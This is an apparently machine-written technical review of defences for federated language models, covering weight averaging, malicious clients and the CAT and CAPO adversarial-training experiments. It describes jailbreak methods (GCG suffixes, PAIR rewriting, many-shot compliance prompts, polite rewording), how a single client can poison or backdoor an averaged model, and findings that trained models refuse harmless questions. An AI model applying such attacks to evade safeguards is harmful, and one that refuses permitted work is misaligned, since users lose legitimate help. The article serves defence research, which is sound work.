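# Embedding-space adversarial training and geometric median aggregation for robust federated language models

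## Federated training of language models and its two kinds of attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Each data holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is too private to upload.

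With large language models, the clients are more often institutions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Large Language Models and Federated Learning*, give the example of three hospitals that want a medical language model, but none has enough text alone and privacy rules stop them from pooling it. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories are in a similar position. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained together by exchanging and averaging model weights, while each laboratory kept its documents. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, reported finished federated runs for Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, with a 70-billion run still under way. These runs used public scientific papers split three ways, so that the team could compare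 the result with a model trained on all the papers. Commercial interest centres on medicine and finance. Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, tested its own federated platform on questions from both fields and found accuracy close to that of training on pooled data, and better than any single institution achieved alone.

A federated language model can be attacked in two ways: someone can fool the finished model with altered inputs, or a client can corrupt the model during training. *FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against each. Clients train against small worst-case changes to their inputs, and the server merges the client models by their geometric median instead of their average.

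### One round of federated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general language and trains it further on a narrower set of texts. In the federated version, the server sends the starting model to all the clients or a random selection of them. Each client runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, perhaps for several passes, and returns the changed parameters. The server averages these and sends out the result to start the next round.

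McMahan and colleagues called their averaging rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

$w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. If two clients take part, one with 6,000 examples and one with 2,000, their parameters are weighted by three quarters and one quarter.

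Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a better or worse model, depending on whether they started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognising networks on separate data and averaged their parameters. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but clearly better than both when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg gives every client the same starting model in each round, as in the second case.

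Sending whole language models back and forth is expensive. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 130 gigabytes, by Carlson's figure, and a server that merges several copies needs memory for all of them. Most federated fine-tuning therefore uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write as

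$$h = W_0X + BAX$$

The matrix $W_0$ belongs to the original model and stays frozen. $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W_0$ and is added to it as a correction. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. Clients train and send only $A$ and $B$. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train corrections to two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers but share only one kind, which reduces communication by a factor of up to 7.8 compared with earlier federated methods, with similar or better performance.

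LoRA complicates the averaging. The server usually averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, but the product of two averages is not generally the average of the products. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, one client might return $B=1, A=1$ and another $B=-1, A=-1$. Both propose the same correction, $BA=1$, but $A$ and $B$ each average to $0$, so the merged correction is $0$. Wu and colleagues list LoRA-FAIR, a method that adds a repair step on the server for this kind of bias.

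Clients' updates differ even when every client is honest. A children's hospital and a cardiology clinic keep different notes about different patients, so gradient descent moves their copies of the model in different directions. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples do not behave like random draws from one common source. Merging conflicting updates slows training and can lower the model's quality. Wu and colleagues show that the gap between full fine-tuning and lighter, LoRA-type methods widens as the clients' data grow less alike. These differences also make it harder for the server to screen out sabotage, because an update far from all the others may come from a saboteur or from the only children's hospital in the group.

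### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model's first layer then looks up a vector for each number. This vector, called the token's embedding, often contains several thousand real numbers. Every later layer works on the embeddings or on values computed from them.

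The difference matters to anyone searching for an input that makes the model fail. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The loss changes smoothly as the embeddings change, so it has a gradient, which gives how quickly the loss would rise if each coordinate of each vector increased slightly. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can compute this gradient, move the embeddings a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

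Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Tokens 512 and 513 are adjacent only in the vocabulary list, and nothing lies halfway between them. A search for adversarial text therefore has to try substitutions. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token and roughly $10^{90}$ ways to fill all twenty places. More efficient searches avoid most of these candidates, but Pang and colleagues still give the computation they require as a main reason to work with embeddings. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the same obstacle in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and adds that an altered text should keep its meaning.

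Working with embeddings takes less compute but is less realistic. A slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so no user could type it. Only experiments can show whether a model that withstands such shifts also withstands hostile text.

### The attacker at the input and the attacker among the clients

NIST classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle in which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker can change only the input to a model that has already been trained. For a language model, this might mean rewording an exam question so that the model answers it incorrectly, or adding a string of odd characters to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training. A malicious client in a federated system can train its copy of the model on bad examples, or skip training and return arbitrary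 numbers.

Averaging does not protect against the malicious client. If nine clients return 1 and the tenth returns 491, the average is $(9+491)/10 = 50$. The tenth client can make the average $-200$ by sending $-2009$.

The same trick works on millions of parameters at once, and unequal weights do not prevent it. *Byzantine* is the field's word for a participant that may send anything at all, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proved that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one such participant. The argument is short. Suppose the server computes $\sum_k \lambda_k v_k$ from updates $v_k$ with fixed weights $\lambda_k$, and client $m$, whose weight is not zero, wants the result to be $u$. It sends

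$$v_m=\frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(u-\sum_{k\neq m}\lambda_k v_k\Big)$$

and the server obtains exactly $u$. To hit $u$ precisely the client must know what the others sent. To ruin the model it needs no such knowledge, since any sufficiently large vector will do. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) makes the same point about averaged gradients, which a single bad machine can skew completely.

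A server could notice a 491 among the ones and discard it, so real attackers have reason to be subtler. Some plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the model performs normally in ordinary tests. NIST reports that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients do not take part regularly, and that attacks meant to lower overall accuracy usually require a large share of the clients.

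Adversarial training defends against evasion by training the model on inputs altered to make it fail. Robust aggregation defends against malicious clients by replacing the server's averaging of updates with a rule that limits how much a minority of them can change the result. However, NIST warns that a malicious client can design its update to evade many of these rules, and that stronger attacks have broken many published defences against altered inputs.

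Success against one attacker is also weak evidence of success against the other. If all ten clients in a federation are honest and train on ordinary text, a robust server rule has no saboteur to exclude, and it does not teach the model to cope with altered prompts. If nine clients train adversarially but the server still averages, the tenth can still send 491 and distort the average. An experiment with altered test questions therefore gives very little evidence about sabotage during training, and vice versa, so researchers have to run both to assess both defences.

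The two threats can overlap. Every client receives the model, so a client that wants to craft hostile inputs can compute gradients on its own copy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) concluded that federated learning increases the need for defences against attackers with full access to the model. A client might also use its updates to create a weakness, such as a backdoor, that it exploits later. According to the same survey, work on how attacks during training affect a model's later vulnerability was speculative and largely unexplored.

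### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and finds the permitted alteration $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. In the outer part, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. The set $\mathcal{S}$ defines which alterations are permitted, usually by capping the size of $\delta$ at some radius $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where $x$ is a grid of pixel values. For a language model, $x$ can stand for the embeddings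 of a prompt.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of the version for images is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The gradient shows which way to move each coordinate to raise the loss, $\alpha$ sets the length of the move, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the point back if it leaves the permitted region. After a few steps, the trainer updates the model on the altered input as though it were an ordinary example.

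PGD could in principle miss a much worse alteration nearby. Mądry and colleagues looked for one by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were all similar. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best digit recogniser kept more than 89% accuracy, and a classifier for the small colour photographs in CIFAR10 kept 46%. These figures apply only to alterations inside $\mathcal{S}$, and a model trained against changes of radius $\varepsilon$ has no guarantee against larger changes or other kinds of change.

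Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network per update, where normal training takes one. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, or clean accuracy, according to NIST.

The companion measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. For dangerous requests, each attempt to draw out a harmful answer normally counts as an attack. For questions with a right answer, researchers often count only attacks on questions that the model answered correctly before the alteration. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and altering the questions makes 20 of those 80 answers wrong. Clean accuracy is 80%, the attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%, and accuracy under attack is 60%. A low attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy, because a model that answers "B" to every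 multiple-choice question has an attack success rate of zero.

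## Adversarial training on embeddings in a single language model: the CAT and CAPO experiments

Researchers first trained language models on shifted embeddings to make them more accurate rather than safer. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) did this with BERT and RoBERTa, models of up to a few hundred million parameters that classify text instead of writing it. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, the method raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains were surprising because adversarial training usually lowers an image model's accuracy on unaltered images. The paper cites losses of as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

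FreeLB is a computationally efficient form of projected gradient descent on word embeddings. Each attack step uses a backward pass to find its direction, and the same pass can also compute a gradient for the model's parameters. Standard adversarial training uses the parameter gradient only after the attack is complete, whereas FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and then updates the model once. The model therefore learns from a series of shifted inputs with about as much computation as the attack alone requires.

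Zhu and colleagues chose to perturb embeddings rather than words because swapping a word can change the right answer, and only a human reader could check each case. They measured robustness by how far the loss could rise when the embeddings moved within a small radius, and did not test against adversarial text. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median worst-case rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB training and 0.00061 after normal training.

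Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a penalty on the model for changing its mind:

$$\mathcal{R}_s(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedded sentence, $\tilde{x}_i$ is a shifted copy, and $\ell_s$ measures how much the model's two outputs differ. The penalty does not use the correct answer. One gradient step was enough to find the shift, which was limited to a radius of $10^{-5}$. SMART also kept each updated model close to the previous one.

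With both ingredients, BERT's accuracy on RTE, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. The embedding penalty accounted for little of that gain, since accuracy was still 70.8% without it. The penalty made more difference on the much larger MNLI set, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with both ingredients but only to 84.8% without the penalty. Jiang and colleagues ran one test on adversarial text, a set of inference questions collected to mislead language models, and RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%.

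FreeLB is still in use, but the computation it requires still deters some researchers. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging logical arguments that scored the same with FreeLB as with a consistency penalty requiring less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model because the repeated forward passes multiplied the training time.

### The price of attacking with real words

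Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, wordings that get an answer anyway. One of the strongest automatic attacks of the time was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of odd-looking tokens to the end of a request. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to propose hundreds of token swaps, runs the model on every candidate and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

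GCG takes too much compute to attack each training example from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improved them throughout training, a method they called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. For each model update, they drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five more GCG steps on them and trained the model to refuse them. Every 50 updates, they reset a fifth of the pool. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

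This adversarial training worked well against GCG, the attack used during training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

Even with the pool, five GCG steps on one prompt take $5\times 513+5=2{,}570$ passes through the model, because each step requires evaluating 512 candidates, one further evaluation and one backward pass. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which take 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward. They asked whether a model trained only against shifted embeddings would also withstand attacks made of words.

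### CAT, step by step

Their main method is CAT, for continuous adversarial training. It starts from a prompt $x$ made of tokens $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$. The attack adds a separate vector to each one:

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Each token can thus move anywhere inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around its normal position. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings, so a value of 0.05 lets each token move by up to about 5% of a typical embedding's length. The limit applies per token, so the attack can make a larger total change to a long prompt than to a short one.

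The attack has a target. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the attacker only tries to make the correct answer less likely, and any mistake will do. Someone attacking a chat model wants a particular kind of mistake, so every harmful request in the training set comes with the beginning of a compliant answer, $\hat{y}$, such as "Sure, here are the steps". The attack repeats the following move ten times:

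$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

This is the PGD step used on images, except that it raises $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to the shifted prompt. The formula omits the projection back onto the ball, which works as before.

The model then trains on the shifted prompt. Write $y$ for the safe answer, which in these experiments was always "Sorry, I can't do that." CAT minimises

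$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term, the "toward" loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third, the utility loss, is computed on ordinary conversations $\mathcal{D}_u$ with no attack, because a model trained only on the other two terms can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Each training batch held seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, and the utility loss had twice the weight of each of the others.

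R2D2's loss has the same three parts as CAT's, but its away loss is $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta))$, which flattens out near zero once the harmful answer is unlikely. CAT's away loss is the logarithm of a probability, which has no lower bound, and in early trials it came to dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off at −5, a probability of about 0.7%, below which further reductions barely affect the training loss. They also tried R2D2's away loss but found no model that was both robust and useful.

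### CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations

A utility dataset is a nuisance to choose, and it can pull the model's behaviour in directions that have nothing to do with safety. CAPO, short for continuous adversarial preference optimisation, does without one by using the original model as an anchor. It runs the same attack on the embeddings and then computes

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)},\qquad \ell_\beta(h)=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

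$\theta_0$ stands for the original model's parameters, which stay frozen. The number $h$ measures how much more strongly the new model prefers the refusal, under attack, than the original model did on the clean prompt. Training minimises $\ell_\beta$, which is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of this loss, apparently left over from a related method, and taken literally it would reward the model for missing the target.)

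With $\beta=0.25$ the target is $h=2$, a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the original model makes the refusal twice as likely as the harmful answer, CAPO aims to make it about fifteen times as likely while the prompt is under attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss just as undershooting does, so the loss does not reward an ever stronger preference for refusal. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target.

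The original model, which serves as the anchor for training, always receives the clean prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked its input too, training became unstable, probably because the original model no longer reflected sensible behaviour.

### What happened to five small models

The team fine-tuned five open instruction-tuned models: Gemma (2 billion parameters), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), and Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2 (7 billion each). They trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers and stored the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. They took the harmful requests for training from HarmBench's training set. They tested safety on only the first 40 requests in its test set, because attacks such as GCG require so much computation.

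To measure how much ability the models had lost through adversarial training, the CAT and CAPO experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten. They also used Harmless, a list of 40 innocent requests written for the experiments, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". These were phrased in the same commanding style as the dangerous requests in HarmBench.

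The table gives the main results, as percentages except for MT-Bench. The last two columns are attack success rates, so lower is better. Where the paper's results table, text and bar chart disagree, this table gives both figures.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
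| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 or 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| | CAPO | 54.1 | 5.30 | 64 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
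| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 97.5 or 99 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 10 |
| | CAPO | 59.7 | not shown | 72.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 40 or 60 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 0 or 10 |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | 5 | 0 |

The results table labels the Zephyr model with an MMLU score of 56.7 as CAPO, but the label should almost certainly be CAT. The bar chart by Xhonneux and colleagues shows the same score under CAT, they attribute the 10% PAIR result to CAT in the text, and their list of settings includes Zephyr only for CAT. The CAPO results for Mistral and Zephyr appear only in the chart.

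GCG became much less effective against every model after adversarial training. On Zephyr it went from 30 successes in 40 attempts to two at most, a larger drop than chance could plausibly explain. Robustness to attacks on embeddings therefore does transfer to attacks that use words, at least those like GCG. The results of zero successes are less certain, because a model with a true attack success rate of 7% would still show none in 40 attempts about one time in twenty.

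CAT worked poorly against the PAIR attack. PAIR still broke Mistral 31 times out of 40, down from 36, and CAT made no difference on Phi-3-mini. CAPO did far better on both models. CAT's poor results may be partly because PAIR changes the whole wording of a request, so the new prompt's embeddings can lie well outside the small balls on which CAT trained. But CAPO used the same kind of ball and mostly avoided the problem, so the loss function must matter too.

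CAT did better against two other attacks. One fills the prompt with 64 examples of the model complying before it makes the real request. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original Phi-3-mini, 17.5% of the time against the CAPO version, and never against the CAT version. The other attack adapts its wording to the model under attack. It succeeded every time against the original Phi-3-mini and never against either trained version.

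These results are now historical. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models anywhere near 70 billion parameters. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still uses CAT as a baseline for its own variant.

### The refusals that benchmarks missed

Adversarial training appears to lower MMLU scores only slightly. The largest loss in the table is 3.6 points, for Zephyr and for Mistral under CAT. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell more sharply, by about a quarter, from 7.28 to 5.51.

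Part of the difference comes from the chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message that mark where the message ends and the model's reply should begin. Chat products always use it. Researchers usually ran safety attacks with the template, but they ran MMLU without it. The model was therefore in conversation mode when they measured its safety and in something closer to text-completion mode when they measured its knowledge. As a result, a model can refuse nearly everything when the template is used and still score well on MMLU.

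The problem is even harder to detect with the ARC science questions, another common benchmark. The standard test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. The model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse.

When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions using the template, the original models refused none. Zephyr refused 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2. Phi-3-mini and Mistral each refused 20 after CAT, and Phi-3-mini refused two after CAPO. Zephyr's 217 refusals after CAT are only 3.8% of the questions, but these are harmless school and university questions.

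R2D2 did much worse than CAT on the paper's Harmless list. Zephyr answered 42.5% of the requests after R2D2 and 97.5% after CAT. (The results table gives 99%, which is impossible with 40 requests because each counts for 2.5 points. Mistral's 64% is impossible for the same reason.) The R2D2 model seems to have learned to recognise a style of sentence. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The MMLU refusals are a reason for caution about the contrast between the two methods, because by that measure CAT was closer to R2D2 than to the original model. CAT's results on the Harmless list also varied considerably between models. After CAT, Gemma and Mistral answered every request, while Phi-3-mini fell from 97.5% to 65%.

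The team also rewrote the harmful HarmBench requests in polite language and tested them with no other attack. The original Zephyr complied with 52.5% of them, the CAT version with none and the R2D2 version with 12.5%. CAT cut Mistral's rate from 42.5% to 15%. Under CAPO, Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of only two requests.

CAT made Zephyr refuse more safe requests than the Harmless list had suggested. *MixAT* (2025) retested the published CAT version of Zephyr on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version 50.8% and the R2D2 version 33.6%. On the Harmless list, the same CAT model again scored 97.5%. The model can evidently tell plainly harmless requests from dangerous ones, but it still refuses about half of the safe prompts that contain alarming language.

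The same retest was less favorable to CAT's safety. PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against the published Zephyr model, far above the maximum of 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues had found. *MixAT* also measured the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded, which was 70% for CAT and 77.5% for R2D2. Because an attacker can try one method after another, this share reflects the real danger better than the success rate of any single attack.

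Other retests found a smaller increase in over-refusal. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), CAT lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 92.4% to 83.6% on Mistral, but only from 97.2% to 96.6% on a newer Llama model. The training data included 150 XSTest examples, separate from those used for testing, which may partly explain the smaller increase. If so, over-refusal depends heavily on which ordinary requests the trainer includes, and can be partly corrected.

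Over-refusal can also change during a single training run. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* tracked R2D2 across saved versions of the model. Early versions resisted every attack in a fixed test set, but they also refused more safe prompts than later versions did and failed a basic usefulness check. As later versions became more helpful, the attacks began to work again. GCG attacks adapted to the model succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

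### Was it the attack, and how large should it be?

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained models with CAPO's preference loss but without the embedding attack, to test whether fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals was enough to make them safer. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With the embedding attack, Gemma's rate had dropped from 70% to 17.5%, so CAPO's safety gain came from training on the shifted embeddings.

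The paper did not report the same check for CAT, but the 2024 retests include one. GCG succeeded 63.5% of the time against the original Mistral model, 57.5% after training on refusals alone and 19.9% after CAT. PAIR succeeded 69.7% of the time against the original, 43.4% after refusal training alone and 45.7% after CAT, so the embedding attack added nothing to Mistral's defence against PAIR. It did help on Gemma 7B, where PAIR succeeded 29.5% of the time after refusal training alone and 14.8% after CAT.

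The radius $\varepsilon$ should control the balance between safety and usefulness. To study it, Xhonneux and colleagues trained several Gemma models with CAPO and measured each one's GCG loss, which is the loss that remains after GCG tries to force a harmful answer. A high GCG loss means that the attack is failing. The models ranged from one with a GCG loss of 14.9 and an MMLU score of zero to one with a GCG loss near zero and an MMLU score of about 39%, the same as the original Gemma's. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so the first model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

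The paper shows a clear trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but contradicts itself about which one a larger radius $\varepsilon$ favors. The main text links larger $\varepsilon$ to more robustness and less usefulness, as expected. The appendix describes the reverse, with GCG loss falling and MMLU rising as $\varepsilon$ grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. The listed settings do not resolve this. They give $\varepsilon=0.1$ for the main Gemma CAPO model, which kept an MMLU score of 37.5% and also resisted most GCG attacks. For Gemma and Phi-3-mini under CAT, they give 0.3, where the main text has 0.1. Anyone reusing the method can't safely copy the radius from the paper and has to tune it again.

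The effect of $\beta$ is clearer. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.5, GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and MMLU rose from about 25% to 38%. A smaller $\beta$, which sets a more distant target, made the model safer but less capable.

In the same experiments, the loss under embedding attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 across models trained with different radii. If this held generally, researchers could test models with embedding attacks alone, which take less compute. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of this size across only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained in the same way. The correlation also covers only GCG, the attack on which CAT and CAPO already did well.

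The protection holds only for perturbations within the $\varepsilon$-ball. When the team removed the limit on $\varepsilon$, their embedding attacks broke every model they tried, including those trained with CAT and CAPO. This was a reassuring sanity check, because it showed that the training had not merely made the gradients useless to attackers. Such an attack requires the model's weights, which every client in a federation has.

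### What a client would have to pay

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. Their totals are 165,632,000 passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so the ratio of 299 is for CAPO, and the ratio for CAT would be about 708. Each attack takes the same amount of computation in both methods, but CAT attacks only one example in eight, while CAPO, which uses no ordinary conversations, attacks every example.

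Both ratios may be too high. The R2D2 total is based on 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, and on the batch composition in the published code. Mazeika and colleagues' paper describes 500 updates with eight prompts each. With those settings, the same formula gives roughly 10.5 million passes, about 19 times CAPO's total and 45 times CAT's.

R2D2 took sixteen hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update for their own methods, so CAT's 780 updates would take about 42 minutes on one A100 and CAPO's 360 about 19 minutes. CAT would therefore need about 180 times less processor time than R2D2, but this ratio is only a rough comparison because R2D2's run also included training a raw model to be a chat assistant.

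For a hospital or a bank with modest equipment, the more useful comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning. A CAT batch contains 56 ordinary conversations and eight harmful requests. It takes 152 forward and backward passes: 56 for the conversations, 16 for the toward and away losses, and 80 for the attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples takes 64, so CAT needs about 2.4 times as much computation. A client that ran ten-step attacks on every example, as it might to protect a question-answering model, would need eleven times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning in every round.

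Cutting the attack to a single step would recover most of that. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with CAPO on Gemma, using one step the size of the radius in place of ten small ones. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. The model also lost slightly more ability, with MMLU dropping by 2.5 points instead of 1.4 and accuracy on the easier ARC questions by 4.6 instead of 2.6.

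By their count, the one-step version cuts CAPO's passes to a quarter. It would cut CAT's only by about half, because most of CAT's batch isn't attacked. They tested the one-step version on one model and only against GCG, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would withstand PAIR. A client with little computing power would have good reason to try it, and to check the trained model's refusals with the chat template on.

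## Why embedding perturbations can protect against text attacks, and a test where they did not help

CAT trains a model on vectors that match no word, yet the trained model resists many attacks made of words. The perturbations used in training are much smaller than even a one-word change. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. CAT commonly limits its perturbations to 5% of that length, about one twenty-eighth of the distance. GCG also adds new tokens to the prompt, which CAT's attack never does.

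The protection must therefore come from some wider effect on the model. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (ICLR 2026), Fu and Wang worked out what that effect could be in a much simpler model.

### A transformer simple enough to solve

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Fu and Wang studied a numerical version of it. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples and one unsolved query:

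$$(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),\;x_q,\qquad y_i=w^\top x_i$$

The hidden weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples to predict $y_q=w^\top x_q$. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, preceded by an embedding matrix $W$ that maps each input $x_i$ to $Wx_i$.

During training, the attacker adds a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of each example, much as in CAT. During testing, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, adding a vector of length at most $\rho$ to each of the last $M$ examples. These altered examples at the end of the prompt represent an adversarial suffix like GCG's.

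The training problem has no convenient exact solution, so Fu and Wang replaced its loss with a larger one that does. They then proved a limit on the solved model's error $\mathcal{R}$ under the suffix attack, provided the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs:

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

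The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. The training radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so for a given $W$, a larger radius in embedding space lowers the upper bound on the error from attacks on the inputs.

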